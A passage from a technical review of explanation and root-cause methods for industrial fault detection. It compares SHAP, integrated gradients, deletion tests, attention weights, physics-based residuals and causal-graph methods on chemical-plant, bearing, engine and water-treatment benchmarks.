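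The researchers also made this judgement themselves. They had sorted the faults beforehand by the part of the plant each should affect, and had listed IDV8 as an indirect disturbance of the reactor. The reactor variables from integrated gradients fit that grouping better than SHAP's compressor does. Their discussion also omits SHAP's second-largest score by magnitude, the −3.19 for stripper temperature, which counts against the classification. Stream 4 enters the process at the stripper, so the unit closest to the fault is at the bottom of SHAP's list.

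The two methods also differ on IDV12, IDV18 and IDV20, and nobody can tell which is better on IDV20 because the cause of that fault is unknown. Both methods do well on IDV6 (a loss of the A feed) and IDV7 (a loss of pressure in the C supply), where they highlight the valve on the affected feed.

An agreed account of how each fault spreads through the plant would help in testing explanations, but Nguyen and Chioua found no established one. They instead used propagation paths that earlier papers had inferred from data, and did so for only eight faults.

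### Earlier explanations on the same plant

In *Explainability*, Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021) used layer-wise relevance propagation mainly to improve accuracy. They trained a network, removed the inputs with the lowest relevance, and retrained it, repeating this as long as accuracy on validation data did not fall. To diagnose 17 faults, they first reduced the 52 inputs to 33, which raised average accuracy from 81.90 to 83.15 per cent. They then added ten past readings of each remaining variable, making 363 inputs in all, and pruned those to 235. Accuracy rose from 83.08 to 88.41 per cent.

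This is decent evidence that low relevance identifies inputs the network does not need. The size of the gain is less certain because the layer sizes also changed between rounds. In addition, the written procedure computes relevance on the test data at one step, which could inflate the final score.

Agarwal and colleagues also offer the relevant variables as possible root causes and check each one by plotting it before and after the fault. For IDV1 and IDV2, the variables moved away from their normal values. But Agarwal and colleagues define a root cause as an input that is strongly correlated with the fault and deviates after it, and any symptom can meet that definition. In IDV1, for example, the ratio of A to C changes in stream 4, and the variables with high relevance include the flow of the separate A feed, which the controller probably increases to make up for the missing A.

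Gravanis and colleagues note that an earlier study applied Shapley values to a deep network on this plant, but covered only six faults, all of which most detectors recognise easily. That study computed the values using integrated gradients, with the plant's normal state as the baseline.

Attribution can also explain an alarm from a detector trained without fault labels. In *Break the Trade-Off Relationship between Detection and Diagnosis Performance*, Jang, Moon and colleagues applied SHAP to an adversarial autoencoder, which is trained to make the compressed readings follow a chosen distribution. They tested it on a simulated stirred-tank reactor and the Tennessee Eastman plant, with single and multiple faults, and compared it with reconstruction-based diagnosis. They report that SHAP isolated the faulty variables well and reduced smearing, but they give no figures for this.

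*Comparative Performance of Machine Learning Architectures for Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2026) breaks an autoencoder's reconstruction error into one contribution per variable, 162 minutes into a simulation of IDV4, a fault that changes the inlet temperature of the reactor's cooling water. One variable contributes far more than the others, and the paper takes it to correspond directly to the fault. But no sensor measures the inlet temperature, so this variable can only be a symptom of the fault.

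### Checking a bearing detector against the outer-race frequency

Bearings allow a stricter check because engineers can use their geometry to calculate in advance which frequencies a fault should produce. If a network recognises a pit in the outer race for the same reasons an engineer would, its output should depend on the outer-race fault frequency (BPFO) and its multiples. An ordinary attribution map contains no such reference value, as *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) points out, so someone usually has to judge by eye whether the map is plausible.

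Decker and colleagues found a way to add the reference value. Their networks take raw vibration, so attribution produces 16,000 scores, one for each moment in a quarter of a second. Nobody can read a fault frequency from these. They therefore rewrote the input without changing the network. Any vibration signal x(t) can be expressed as

x(t) = A(t) × cos φ(t)

where A(t) is the envelope and φ(t) is the phase, which tracks the rapid oscillation underneath. If z is the Fourier transform of the envelope, an inverse transform recovers A(t) from z, and multiplying by the stored cos φ(t) restores the original recording. Putting this calculation in front of the network F gives

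G(z) = F(inverse transform of z × cos φ)

G produces the same output as F for the recording, but its inputs are the frequencies of the envelope spectrum. The conversion is one extra linear layer, so integrated gradients or SHAP can run on G without retraining.

They then measured how much of the attribution falls on the BPFO and its first ten multiples, allowing for the usual 2 per cent deviation:

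share = Σ |aᵢ| at fault frequencies / Σ |aᵢ| at all frequencies

Suppose two fault frequencies have attributions of 3 and 1, and four other frequencies have 1 each. The fault frequencies' share of the total attribution is 4/8, or 50 per cent. A second measure is the ratio, in decibels, of the summed squares of the attributions at the fault frequencies to those at the other frequencies. Here it is 10 × log₁₀(10/4), or about 4 decibels. It is negative when the other frequencies have the larger sum.

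Using the Paderborn recordings, Decker and colleagues trained three networks on healthy bearings and bearings with artificial damage at 1,500 turns per minute. They tested the networks on genuine damage at the same speed, then at 900 turns per minute. For comparison, they wrote a simple rule that raises an alarm when the BPFO and its multiples hold more than a certain share of the energy in the envelope spectrum. The table gives recall, the percentage of faults detected, and precision, the percentage of alarms that were correct.

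| Detector | Recall, training data | Recall, genuine damage, same speed | Recall, genuine damage, new speed | Precision, training data | Precision, genuine damage, same speed | Precision, genuine damage, new speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 95.6 | 58.1 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| LSTM | 99.3 | 81.4 | 52.4 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 99.6 |
| Fully connected network | 99.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 98.0 | 95.8 | 48.7 |
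| Envelope rule | 81.5 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 94.9 | 70.1 | 65.7 |

The three networks perform almost identically on the training data. At the new speed, the convolutional network misses 42 per cent of the faults, although its alarms are still nearly always right. The envelope rule finds far more of the faults but also raises many more false alarms. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 0.73 for the network and 0.74 for the rule. The comparison favours the rule somewhat, because the researchers chose its threshold separately for each dataset.

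The attribution shares showed differences between the networks that the training scores did not. On faults that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network had the largest share of attribution at the fault frequencies, followed by the LSTM and the fully connected network. Their recall on genuine damage followed the same order. In one recording of genuine damage, the convolutional network detected the fault mainly from the peak at the BPFO, while the fully connected network relied on several unrelated peaks and missed the fault.

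This is some of the most useful evidence for attribution in fault detection, since an engineer could have computed the shares before seeing any real damage. But three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so the two orders would match by chance one time in six. The researchers also computed the shares at the new speed only for signals that each network classified as faults, which excluded the missed faults, the main problem at that speed.

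The networks also detected some faults that the envelope rule missed. In those cases, little of the attribution fell on the fault frequencies, so the networks must have used other features of the signal, which engineers have no formula for checking.

Decker and colleagues hold the phase fixed, so their scores cover only how often the ringing restarts. The later *CS-SHAP* (2025) also covers the frequency at which the metal rings. It scores each combination of ringing frequency and restart rate, which helps separate fault components that lie close together.

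Even with bearings, the expected frequency is sometimes the wrong reference. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025) compares four attribution methods on the CWRU recordings, after first identifying what distinguishes each class. In the recordings with a damaged ball, it finds components that repeat at the outer-race frequency. A network could therefore classify a ball fault correctly from these components and be marked down for not using the expected frequency. Two of the four methods also did poorly on healthy bearings and ball faults, which lack the strong repeating pattern of a damaged race.

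### Looking for concepts inside the network

Attribution methods score a network's inputs, but an engineer may want to know whether the network responds to a concept such as "ringing that restarts at the outer-race frequency". Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023) tested this in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, using concept activation vectors, a technique from image recognition.

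The researchers simulated 200 vibrations that restart at the ball pass frequency of the outer race (BPFO) and 200 that restart at random rates. Each simulated signal produces a list of activations in the network's last hidden layer, which they treated as a point in space. They then fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The arrow perpendicular to this boundary represents the concept of restarting at the BPFO. For each real recording of an outer-race fault, they calculated whether a small step along the arrow would raise the network's score for that fault. The result is the percentage of recordings for which it would.

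The method requires a flat boundary that separates the two groups. The researchers tried five network designs, and the groups were clearly separable only in DenseNet and ResNet. The other three classified the CWRU recordings just as accurately, so a network can evidently classify them well without representing the concept in this simple form. On artificial damage from Paderborn, even DenseNet and ResNet mostly scored around 50 per cent or lower, which suggests that they were using other patterns.

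On genuine Paderborn damage, DenseNet's concept score was about 80 per cent for outer-race faults and much lower for inner-race faults. The network correctly identified 89 per cent of the outer-race recordings (1,013 of 1,136) but only 60 per cent of the inner-race ones (772 of 1,289). The researchers conclude that it neglects the inner-race frequency. If so, its developers would know what to work on. The match between concept score and accuracy is suggestive, but it rests on one network and two fault types. The score also counts only whether each response is positive, so a barely measurable positive response counts as much as a strong one.

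Researchers can use concept vectors to find only the concepts they have simulated. They have recently begun using sparse autoencoders to search for a network's internal features without choosing them first. A sparse autoencoder represents the activations of one layer as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning.

Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, applied this to Chronos-T5-Large, a time-series forecasting network with 710 million weights. The dictionaries had 8,192 features per layer, of which 64 could be active at once. In one middle layer, 1,024 features responded to a sudden upward shift in level, the change that a step fault such as IDV4 causes in a reading. Removing features from this layer also had the largest effects on the forecasts. A feature that means "this reading has jumped" would be easy for an operator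 to understand.

The evidence is still thin. Across the six places Mishra examined, 82.8 per cent of the features had no label. Removing any one of 392 features made the forecasts worse, which Mishra takes as confirmation that the network uses them all. But in the largest run, removing each of 200 features raised the forecast error by nearly the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Most of that increase probably comes from replacing the real activations with the autoencoder's approximation, which happens whichever feature is removed.

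A recognisable label proves little by itself, because other researchers have extracted seemingly meaningful features from networks with random, untrained weights. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) cites this result as its reason for measuring how changing the features affects the forecasts. Both studies concern forecasting, so it is an open question whether a fault detector contains equally readable features.

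### Deletion tests

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers usually test an attribution by replacing the highest-scoring readings with zeros or noise and measuring how much the network's confidence falls. In *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025), deleting the parts of a recording with the highest integrated gradients lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting random parts. This shows that the scores contain some information about the classifier, but comparison with random deletion is a weak test.

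A stricter version also deletes readings in the opposite order, starting with the least important. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, define the degradation score as

DS = (1/m) Σᵢ (pᵢ, least important first − pᵢ, most important first)

where pᵢ is the network's confidence after i deletions and m is the number of deletions. If confidence averages 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other, DS is 0.5. A perfect ranking can approach 1, and a useless one gives about 0.

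Baer and colleagues then tested whether an attribution with a good degradation score highlights the right place. They generated noise signals of 150 readings and inserted a pattern, such as a pulse or a level shift, at a random position that they recorded. The two classes of signal differed only in the pattern's height or length. They trained two types of deep network, and nearly all the trained models scored above 0.9. They explained the models with plain gradients, integrated gradients and a method that masks part of the input. They scored each explanation by deletion and by how well its highest values matched the readings inside the pattern.

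The two scores correlated only weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. This happened even though the data contained just a single pattern in plain noise, which is far simpler than data from a chemical plant. One plausible reason is that a network may need only part of a long pattern to recognise it. Its attribution can then be faithful to the network but leave most of the pattern unmarked.

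The result also depends on the replacement value. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) investigates this problem. Fault detection is particularly prone to it because engineers usually scale the readings so that zero is the normal average. Replacing readings with zeros therefore makes a faulty recording look healthier but changes a healthy one very little. The same attribution method could then appear excellent on faults and poor on normal operation.

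A deletion test measures what the network depends on, so it cannot separate a cause from a symptom. At the second moment in the motor example, setting the healthy floor sensor's reading to zero changes the detector's output from 1 to −2 and cancels a correct alarm. The test would confirm that the floor sensor matters most to the detector. For IDV8, a deletion test could still show whether the classifier depends on the compressor reading that SHAP ranks first.

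### Agreement between methods

Gravanis and colleagues treat agreement between explanation methods as a reason for confidence. Across all 53 variables, the published scores from integrated gradients and SHAP have a correlation of about 0.91 for IDV11 but only about 0.2 for IDV8. The classifier is 99 per cent accurate on both faults, so an operator cannot tell from its accuracy that the explanation for IDV8 has become unstable.

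Two explanation methods can disagree without either having failed. Maged, Haridy and Shen (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, simulated 1,000 samples from ten sensors, five of which carried information about the fault. A random forest's overall importance scores ranked the sensors notably differently from LIME, which explains a single sample by fitting a simple linear model to the detector's behaviour near it. They attribute this to the scope of the methods, since a sensor can matter for one fault and hardly at all on average.

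That explanation doesn't fit IDV8, where both methods covered the same samples. The choice of baseline could account for some of the gap, but Gravanis and colleagues do not state which baselines they used. An engineer who gets two different lists can tell that neither is safe to act on without a further check. Matching lists are weaker evidence than they seem, because both methods divide up the output of the same network and will both list a symptom if the network relies on one.

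### Matching the manipulated sensor

The most direct way to score an explanation is to check whether the top of the list includes the device where the disturbance entered. Security research has good data for this because the experimenters record which device they tampered with. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) tested eight attribution methods on detectors that predict the next readings and raise an alarm when the prediction error is too large. They used recordings from two real water systems in Singapore, SWaT for treatment and WADI for distribution, and a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant in which they altered one reading at a time.

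Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations and found that ranking sensors by their prediction errors performs poorly across a broad set of attacks. The attribution methods did better, but only when they analysed the readings from the start of the manipulation. Earlier studies had reported success with ranking by error. In one, the sensors with the largest errors led to the right device in eight of ten attacks, and another reported success on two attacks.

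In practice, the detectors tended to raise the alarm either immediately or long after the disturbance began, and explanations computed at those moments were inaccurate. An immediate alarm leaves few abnormal readings to analyse, and by the time of a late one the disturbance has spread and the controllers have responded. Fung and colleagues therefore think attribution could be useful for work that need not happen in real time, such as an investigation after the event. They also found that combining several attribution methods worked better than using any one alone. Small manipulations and manipulations of on/off devices, such as valves, were the hardest to trace.

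Attacks on SWaT show the problem with valves. *ShaTS* (2025) compares ordinary SHAP with a version for time series, and scores both individual devices and the stages of the treatment plant. The percentages are shares of the total attribution.

| Device attacked | Top device, SHAP | Top device, ShaTS | Top stage, SHAP | Top stage, ShaTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve MV101, stage 1 | Flow meter FIT101 (16.6%) | Level sensor LIT101 (31.4%) | Stage 1 (33.6%) | Stage 1 (60.1%) |
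| Pump P102, stage 1 | Pump P102 (11.6%) | Pump P102 (82.1%) | Stage 1 (38.4%) | Stage 1 (73.1%) |
| Valve MV504, stage 5 | Flow meter FIT101 (20.0%) | Pressure sensor PIT502 (13.9%) | Stage 1 (39.4%) | Stage 5 (31.6%) |

Both methods identify the pump but miss the two valves. For MV101, they point to sensors in the same stage as the valve, which would bring an operator close enough to find it. For MV504, ordinary SHAP points to the opposite end of the plant. Overall, the explanations identify the correct stage in five of the six cases but the correct device in only two.

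A newer method has similar gaps. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists results for 24 of the SWaT attacks numbered 1 to 29. The three highest-ranked sensors included every attacked device in seven attacks, some of the attacked devices in another seven, and none in the other ten, which include the attacks on MV101 and MV504.

Even these faults are easier to explain than many real ones, because the experimenters tampered with devices that were inputs to the detector. The right answer was therefore always on the list of inputs. The causes of IDV4 and IDV8 are not, so a researcher could only score an explanation by whether its top-ranked variables belong to the right part of the plant. Both explanations of IDV8 would fail, because the varying feed enters at the stripper and the top-ranked variables belong to the reactor and the compressor.

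## Comparisons of networks built on physics or plant structure

Attribution methods try to explain a network after training. An engineer can instead restrict the network beforehand, so that some of its parts correspond to a frequency, a pipe or a component. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 studies that add physical knowledge to learned models. Changing the network's layout is a hard constraint, because it rules out some functions the network could otherwise learn. If a penalty is added to the training loss instead, the constraint is soft, because the network can still break the physical rule when that improves its predictions enough.

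Adding physics to a network does not seem to reduce its accuracy. In their review, Braun and colleagues found that models with added physics consistently outperformed conventional ones, although most of the evidence concerns lithium-ion batteries and bearings. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who propose a design usually also choose the network it is compared with. Braun and colleagues also examined whether added physics helps with other weaknesses of conventional networks, such as poor generalisation and a lack of interpretability, and concluded that some of the claimed improvements lack sufficient evidence.

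### Filters defined by a frequency

An ordinary convolutional filter that covers 64 vibration readings has 64 free weights, and training can give it any shape. A wavelet layer replaces the free weights with a formula. For the Morlet wavelet, a short burst of oscillation, the weight at time t is

w(t) = exp(−t²/(2s²)) × cos(2πft)

Training then adjusts only the frequency f and the duration s. The filter's output is large wherever the signal oscillates at a frequency near f. If training ends with f at 3,900 hertz, an engineer can compare this value with the frequency at which the bearing's metal rings.

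*Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) uses a bank of these filters as its first layer, then multiplies each filter's output by a learned weight between 0 and 1. According to the paper, ordinary filters are sensitive to changes in shaft speed because they lack physical meaning. But a wavelet's frequency is also fixed after training, so it does not adjust to shaft speed either. A filter tuned to the ringing should be less affected, since the ringing frequency depends mainly on the metal parts and hardly at all on the speed.

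An engineer can read the frequency of the ringing from such a filter, but the fault is identified by how often the ringing restarts. At 12,000 readings per second, the strikes on an outer-race pit in the CWRU bearing come about 112 readings apart, so a 64-reading filter cannot span the gap between them. It picks out the ringing, as the first step of envelope analysis does, and later layers, usually as opaque as before, have to work out how often it restarts. Doing that step in advance can help a great deal, as it did when Vieira and colleagues gave their deep network the envelope spectrum.

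### Networks that follow the pipes

In a chemical plant, the obvious physical knowledge is the drawing that shows how pipes, equipment and control instruments connect. Wu and Zhao (2021), in *Process topology convolutional network model for chemical process fault diagnosis*, built a network on it. Each variable is a node in a graph, and each layer updates a node using only that node and its neighbours:

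hᵢ′ = σ(W × Σⱼ Aᵢⱼhⱼ)

Here hⱼ holds the current values at node j, W contains learned weights, and σ is a simple non-linear function. Aᵢⱼ is zero wherever the drawing shows no connection. Suppose the reactor temperature node is connected to the cooling valve and the water outlet temperature, and A takes a plain average of all three. Under IDV4, the reactor temperature might have returned to normal (0) while the other two remain 3 units too high. The average is 2, so after one layer the reactor node contains information about the fault that its own reading no longer shows. A second layer adds information from the neighbours' neighbours.

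Results on accuracy are mixed. *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning* (Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies, including Wu and Zhao's, in which graphs based on plant knowledge classified faults better than purely data-driven ones. It also cites a study in which graphs learned from data matched or exceeded those based on plant knowledge. *Graph Neural Networks with Trainable Adjacency Matrices for Fault Diagnosis* (2022) reports that networks with learned graphs outperformed recurrent networks on the Tennessee Eastman process. Graph networks may therefore do well for reasons that have little to do with plant knowledge.

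The drawing also makes the network only partly readable, because it shows the routes information could have taken to the output but not which route mattered for a given alarm. The network still outputs a fault name, and the temperature of the incoming cooling water is still not one of its nodes.

### Residuals tied to components

Grey-box models combine known physics with parts fitted to data. Suppose a reactor's cooling circuit has a flow meter, which the Tennessee Eastman plant lacks, and the water normally arrives at 20 °C. An engineer can set up three residuals:

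r1 = water flow − flow expected from the valve signal
r2 = outlet temperature − value expected from the flow and the reactor temperature
r3 = reactor temperature − value expected from the feeds and the heat the water carries away

Physics determines which readings enter each equation and roughly how. A small network trained on normal data learns what the equation leaves out, such as heat lost through the pipe walls.

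If the reactor is at 120 °C and the water enters at the expected 20 °C and gains 40 per cent of the temperature difference, the water should leave at 60 °C. Water that enters at 25 °C leaves at 25 + 0.4 × 95 = 63 °C, so r2 is 3. The third equation uses a warming of 43 degrees, from 20 to 63, when the water really warmed by 38. It therefore overestimates the cooling and predicts too low a reactor temperature, so r3 triggers too. This still happens after the controller has opened the valve, because the equations use the measured flow.

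Now suppose the water is normal but the outlet thermometer reads 3 degrees too high. r2 is again 3, the third equation overestimates the cooling, and r3 triggers in the same direction.

| Residual | Valve sticks | Cooling water arrives warm | Outlet thermometer reads high |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | Triggers | Normal | Normal |
| r2 | Normal | Triggers | Triggers |
| r3 | Normal | Triggers | Triggers |

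Engineers call this a fault signature table. It separates the sticking valve from the warm water, which a list of affected sensors could not do, and it needs no recordings of either fault. But no method that uses only these yes-or-no results can separate the last two columns. The sizes of the residuals differ slightly between those columns, but modelling errors could easily hide the difference. A thermometer on the water inlet would add a fourth residual that triggers only for warm water.

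The table can also show that a fault is not listed. A faulty flow meter would trigger all three residuals, because its reading enters all three equations. The operator would then know that the cause is something new or a combination of listed faults. Jung and Krysander, who propose a framework for combining physical models with learned ones, stress that such conclusions depend on assumptions about which faults can occur and how they affect the system.

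Jung (2020), in *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis*, automated the design of residuals for the air path of a car engine. The starting point is a record of which variables appear in each of 94 equations, without the equations' exact form. A program searches for minimal sets that contain one more equation than unknowns, since the spare equation provides a check. It found 144 candidates, of which 17 suited the method. Each suitable set can become a recurrent network of the form

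xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + T × g(xₜ, uₜ)
rₜ = yₜ − h(xₜ, uₜ)

where x holds internal states such as pressures, u the known inputs, y the sensor reading to predict, and T the time between readings. The functions g and h are small neural networks. Physics determines only which variables each one receives, and training on fault-free data does the rest.

In tests on a real engine, the residuals separated most of the faults, but a leak in the intake manifold overlapped with a fault in the manifold's pressure sensor. Jung finds this reasonable because both are in the same part of the engine, but they need different repairs (a seal or a new sensor). The engine also has few sensors and tightly linked flows, so most of the residuals rely on most of the equations and don't point to any one component.

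The engine study did not include an ordinary network for comparison. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (Jung, 2019) showed in an earlier simulation that residuals of this kind can locate faults absent from the training data.

### Competing methods on the same engine

*A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) compared six teams' methods on such an engine. The teams received data from one fault-free drive and seven with faults, each about half an hour long, along with the engine's equations but not their numerical constants. The tests used fault sizes that were not in the training data. The last column below gives the percentage of correctly detected faults for which the method ranked the true fault first.

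| Method (four of the six) | False alarms (%) | Faults detected (%) | True fault ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions with inputs chosen mainly from physics | 0.0 | 83.1 | 85.5 |
| Neuro-fuzzy system | 0.1 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Small neural residual models with classifiers | 7.8 | 87.3 | 50.1 |
| Two autoencoders with a classifier | 63.8 | 78.6 | 42.3 |

The best method at identifying faults fits four short equations instead of a neural network and keeps updating their coefficients. One equation, for example, predicts a pressure from the throttle position and its square. A fault changes the relation between the readings, so the coefficients change. The team's signature table also has an overlap, because one set of coefficients reacts to both a manifold leak and a faulty air-flow sensor. Another equation reacts to the leak but not to the sensor fault, so it can tell them apart.

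The result shows that a readable method can win when fault data are scarce. It is unclear how much of the 43-point gap to the autoencoders comes from the physics, because the teams also differed in many other ways and nobody ran the same network with and without physics.

Another team tried to derive a signature table from the supplied equations and failed. In their analysis, sets of equations that used the same sensors had different fault sensitivities, so a network fitted to those sensors had no single pattern to match. A second analysis found that every residual was sensitive to every fault. The team attributed this to feedback loops and the connections between the engine's parts, and used classifiers instead.

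Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, who won the 2025 competition on this engine, describe a similar experience in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. They chose four small networks whose signature table separates all four faults in theory. The table could not do so consistently with noisy, limited data, so they replaced it with a neural classifier that takes the four residuals as input. The classifier gave the true fault an average probability of 73.8 per cent, but this was measured on its training data. For the smaller leak, it gave almost equal probabilities to the leak (33.6 per cent) and the air-flow sensor (33.7 per cent). The classifier also needs labelled faults, which the table was supposed to make unnecessary.

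The final test used city driving, which was new to the system. The average probability assigned to the true fault was 66.2 per cent, compared with 77.6 per cent for the same fault types on the earlier data. The separate autoencoder that raised the alarms gave false alarms 91.3 per cent of the time on fault-free driving. The part built on the engine's structure was therefore less affected by the change, but its task was easier in one respect, because it had to choose between known faults while the autoencoder had to recognise an unfamiliar kind of normal driving.

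### Attention weights as explanations

Many recent detectors use attention, in which the network computes how much weight to give each sensor when it updates another. If eᵢⱼ is the network's raw score for sensor j when it updates sensor i, the weight is

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Operators shown these weights could mistake them for shares of importance, because they add up to one. But the network multiplies each weight by the content of the sensor's signal, so a weight of 0.67 on a value of 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.09 on a value of 50 contributes 4.5. Later layers may then discard either contribution.

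Ammar Khodja and colleagues tested whether attention weights reflect the physical connections in a plant. They trained an attention-based autoencoder on normal Tennessee Eastman data and ranked all pairs of its 35 variables by attention weight. They counted how many of the highest-ranked pairs were among 22 pairs with a known physical link.

| Highest-ranked pairs | Known links found by attention | Known links found by plain correlation |
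|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 |
| 20 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 | 2 | 6 |
| 50 | 2 | 7 |

If a link counts in either direction, a random ranking of the 1,190 ordered pairs would put about one known link in the top 30 and two in the top 50. Attention did no better. With four other settings, the network found at most one link in the top 30, and a second table in the paper lists one rather than two for the original setting.

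The test has weaknesses. Its list of control loops pairs the reactor's cooling-water flow with the reactor level, although the loop that matters for IDV4 connects that flow with the reactor temperature. The network was also a mediocre detector and hardly beat chance at separating IDV4 from normal operation (0.515, where 0.5 is guessing). One likely reason is that the researchers subtracted each window's average, which removes a lasting change in the valve position. A better detector might learn attention weights that match the plant's physics more closely, but researchers would have to test that before presenting the weights as a diagnosis.

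Evidence on the other side is less direct. Hayat, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *A process-guided uncertainty-aware deep learning framework*, report 93.6 per cent accuracy on the Tennessee Eastman process, better than their baseline models, and show attention concentrated on reliable sensors that matter to the process. However, they had built each sensor's reliability and its centrality in the process into the attention calculation, so the result partly reflects their design. *Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) reports that a graph learned with a causal method agreed with the known plant graph, while one based on correlation did not. This suggests that a network can recover plant structure if it is trained to, but it doesn't show that attention weights learned from reconstruction alone reflect that structure.

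### The dispute over interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for readable models in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the inputs are already meaningful quantities. She counts physical constraints as a form of interpretability, so grey-box residuals qualify as interpretable.

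Fault detection offers some support. The regressions on the engine were better than every opaque model at identifying the fault, and in Decker and colleagues' bearing tests a simple envelope rule matched a convolutional network's F1 score at a new shaft speed. But at the original speed, the rule missed nearly six times as many real faults as the network.

A readable part of a network can also encode a mere correlation. Training may tune a wavelet filter to 3,900 hertz because damaged bearings ring at that frequency, or because the test rig hums at that frequency whenever the damaged bearings are installed. An engineer cannot tell which from the frequency alone, but seeing it may lead them to suspect the hum and test for it.

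*An interpretable unsupervised Bayesian network model for fault detection and diagnosis* comes closer to what an operator needs. It represents a process as a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution given its parents, and it can combine data with engineers' knowledge. After an alarm, the model checks whether each variable is unusual by itself and whether it is unusual given its parents. The second check can show that a healthy component is only passing on a disturbance. This works only if the graph's arrows point from cause to effect, and a graph can fit data from normal operation well even with some arrows reversed.

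The remaining objection is that these networks take work to build. Braun and colleagues list high implementation effort and the need for complete system knowledge among the drawbacks of physical models, which are also specific to one system. A grey-box design needs less of both because small networks can learn the unknown functions, but someone still has to specify which variables belong in each equation. The six teams in the engine competition received that information, but Jung and colleagues note that they made only limited use of it.

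## Tests of causal methods on faults with a known origin

Networks built on plant structure need an engineer to specify which variables belong together. Causal methods need similar knowledge, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, but many try to learn it from recordings. Researchers test these methods mainly by fault injection, in which they cause a fault on purpose, run the method, and check whether it ranks the right component near the top.

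### From the alarm to a ranked list

After an alarm, the software needs a causal graph and the time the fault began, which splits the recording into a normal period and a faulty one. Using only the normal period, it fits an equation for each variable that predicts it from its parents in the graph. It then applies the equations to the faulty period and ranks the variables by how far their readings depart from the predictions.

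In fault A of the three-variable chain, the readings are 5, 10 and 10 and the departures are 5, 0 and 0, so the first component ranks first. This is the noise-term calculation from the theory of structural causal models, but here the graph, the equations and the onset time are estimates, any of which may be wrong.

Engineers can draw the causal graph themselves. In *A New Mechanism Model-Assisted Spatiotemporal Information Fusion Quality-Related Fault Diagnosis Method*, Hua, Dong and colleagues derived one from physical models of a hot strip mill, which rolls heated steel into thin strip. They added "virtual" variables to represent connections that the measured variables could not express. After an alarm, a contribution plot identifies the abnormal variables, and the graph shows how these influence one another. The researchers report that this identified the root cause accurately, but few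 plants have physical models of every unit.

One way to learn the graph from data is Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. It tests whether the past of one variable, X, helps to predict another, Y:

Yₜ = c + Σₖ aₖYₜ₋ₖ + Σₖ bₖXₜ₋ₖ + eₜ

The sums run over a chosen number of past readings, a, b and c are fitted constants, and eₜ is the prediction error. The analyst also fits the equation without the X terms. If including the X terms reduces the error by more than chance would explain, X "Granger-causes" Y, and the software draws an arrow from X to Y.

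One variable can help to predict another without causing it. If an unmeasured disturbance reaches one sensor ten minutes before another, the first sensor's readings help to predict the second's, and the test adds a false arrow from the first to the second. The test may also miss an effect that takes only seconds, because the usual Tennessee Eastman readings are three minutes apart.

Other methods use conditional-independence tests. The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables become independent once the values of some others are known. In the chain, X1 and X3 are correlated, but X1 gives no further information about X3 once X2 is known, so the algorithm correctly removes the link between them.

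The PC algorithm cannot tell which way the links in a chain of three variables point. X1 → X2 → X3 and X3 → X2 → X1 produce the same pattern of independence, although the first starts at X1 and the second at X3. The algorithm also assumes that independent variables have no causal link. Feedback control violates this assumption. In Kennaway's simulation, the disturbance acted directly on the controlled quantity but was almost uncorrelated with it, so the PC algorithm would probably delete the link between them.

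### Top-k accuracy

Researchers usually score the ranked lists with top-k accuracy, written AC@k. For faults with a single origin, this is the share whose true origin is among the first k candidates. If a method ranks the true origin 1st, 1st, 2nd, 4th and 7th in five tests, AC@1 is 0.4, AC@3 is 0.6 and AC@5 is 0.8. Another common score, Avg@5, is the mean of AC@1 to AC@5, which here is (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8)/5 = 0.64.

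A random ranking has an expected Avg@5 of 0.25 with 12 candidates and less than 0.05 with 64, so a score means little unless the reader knows how many components the system has.

### Causal graphs for process data

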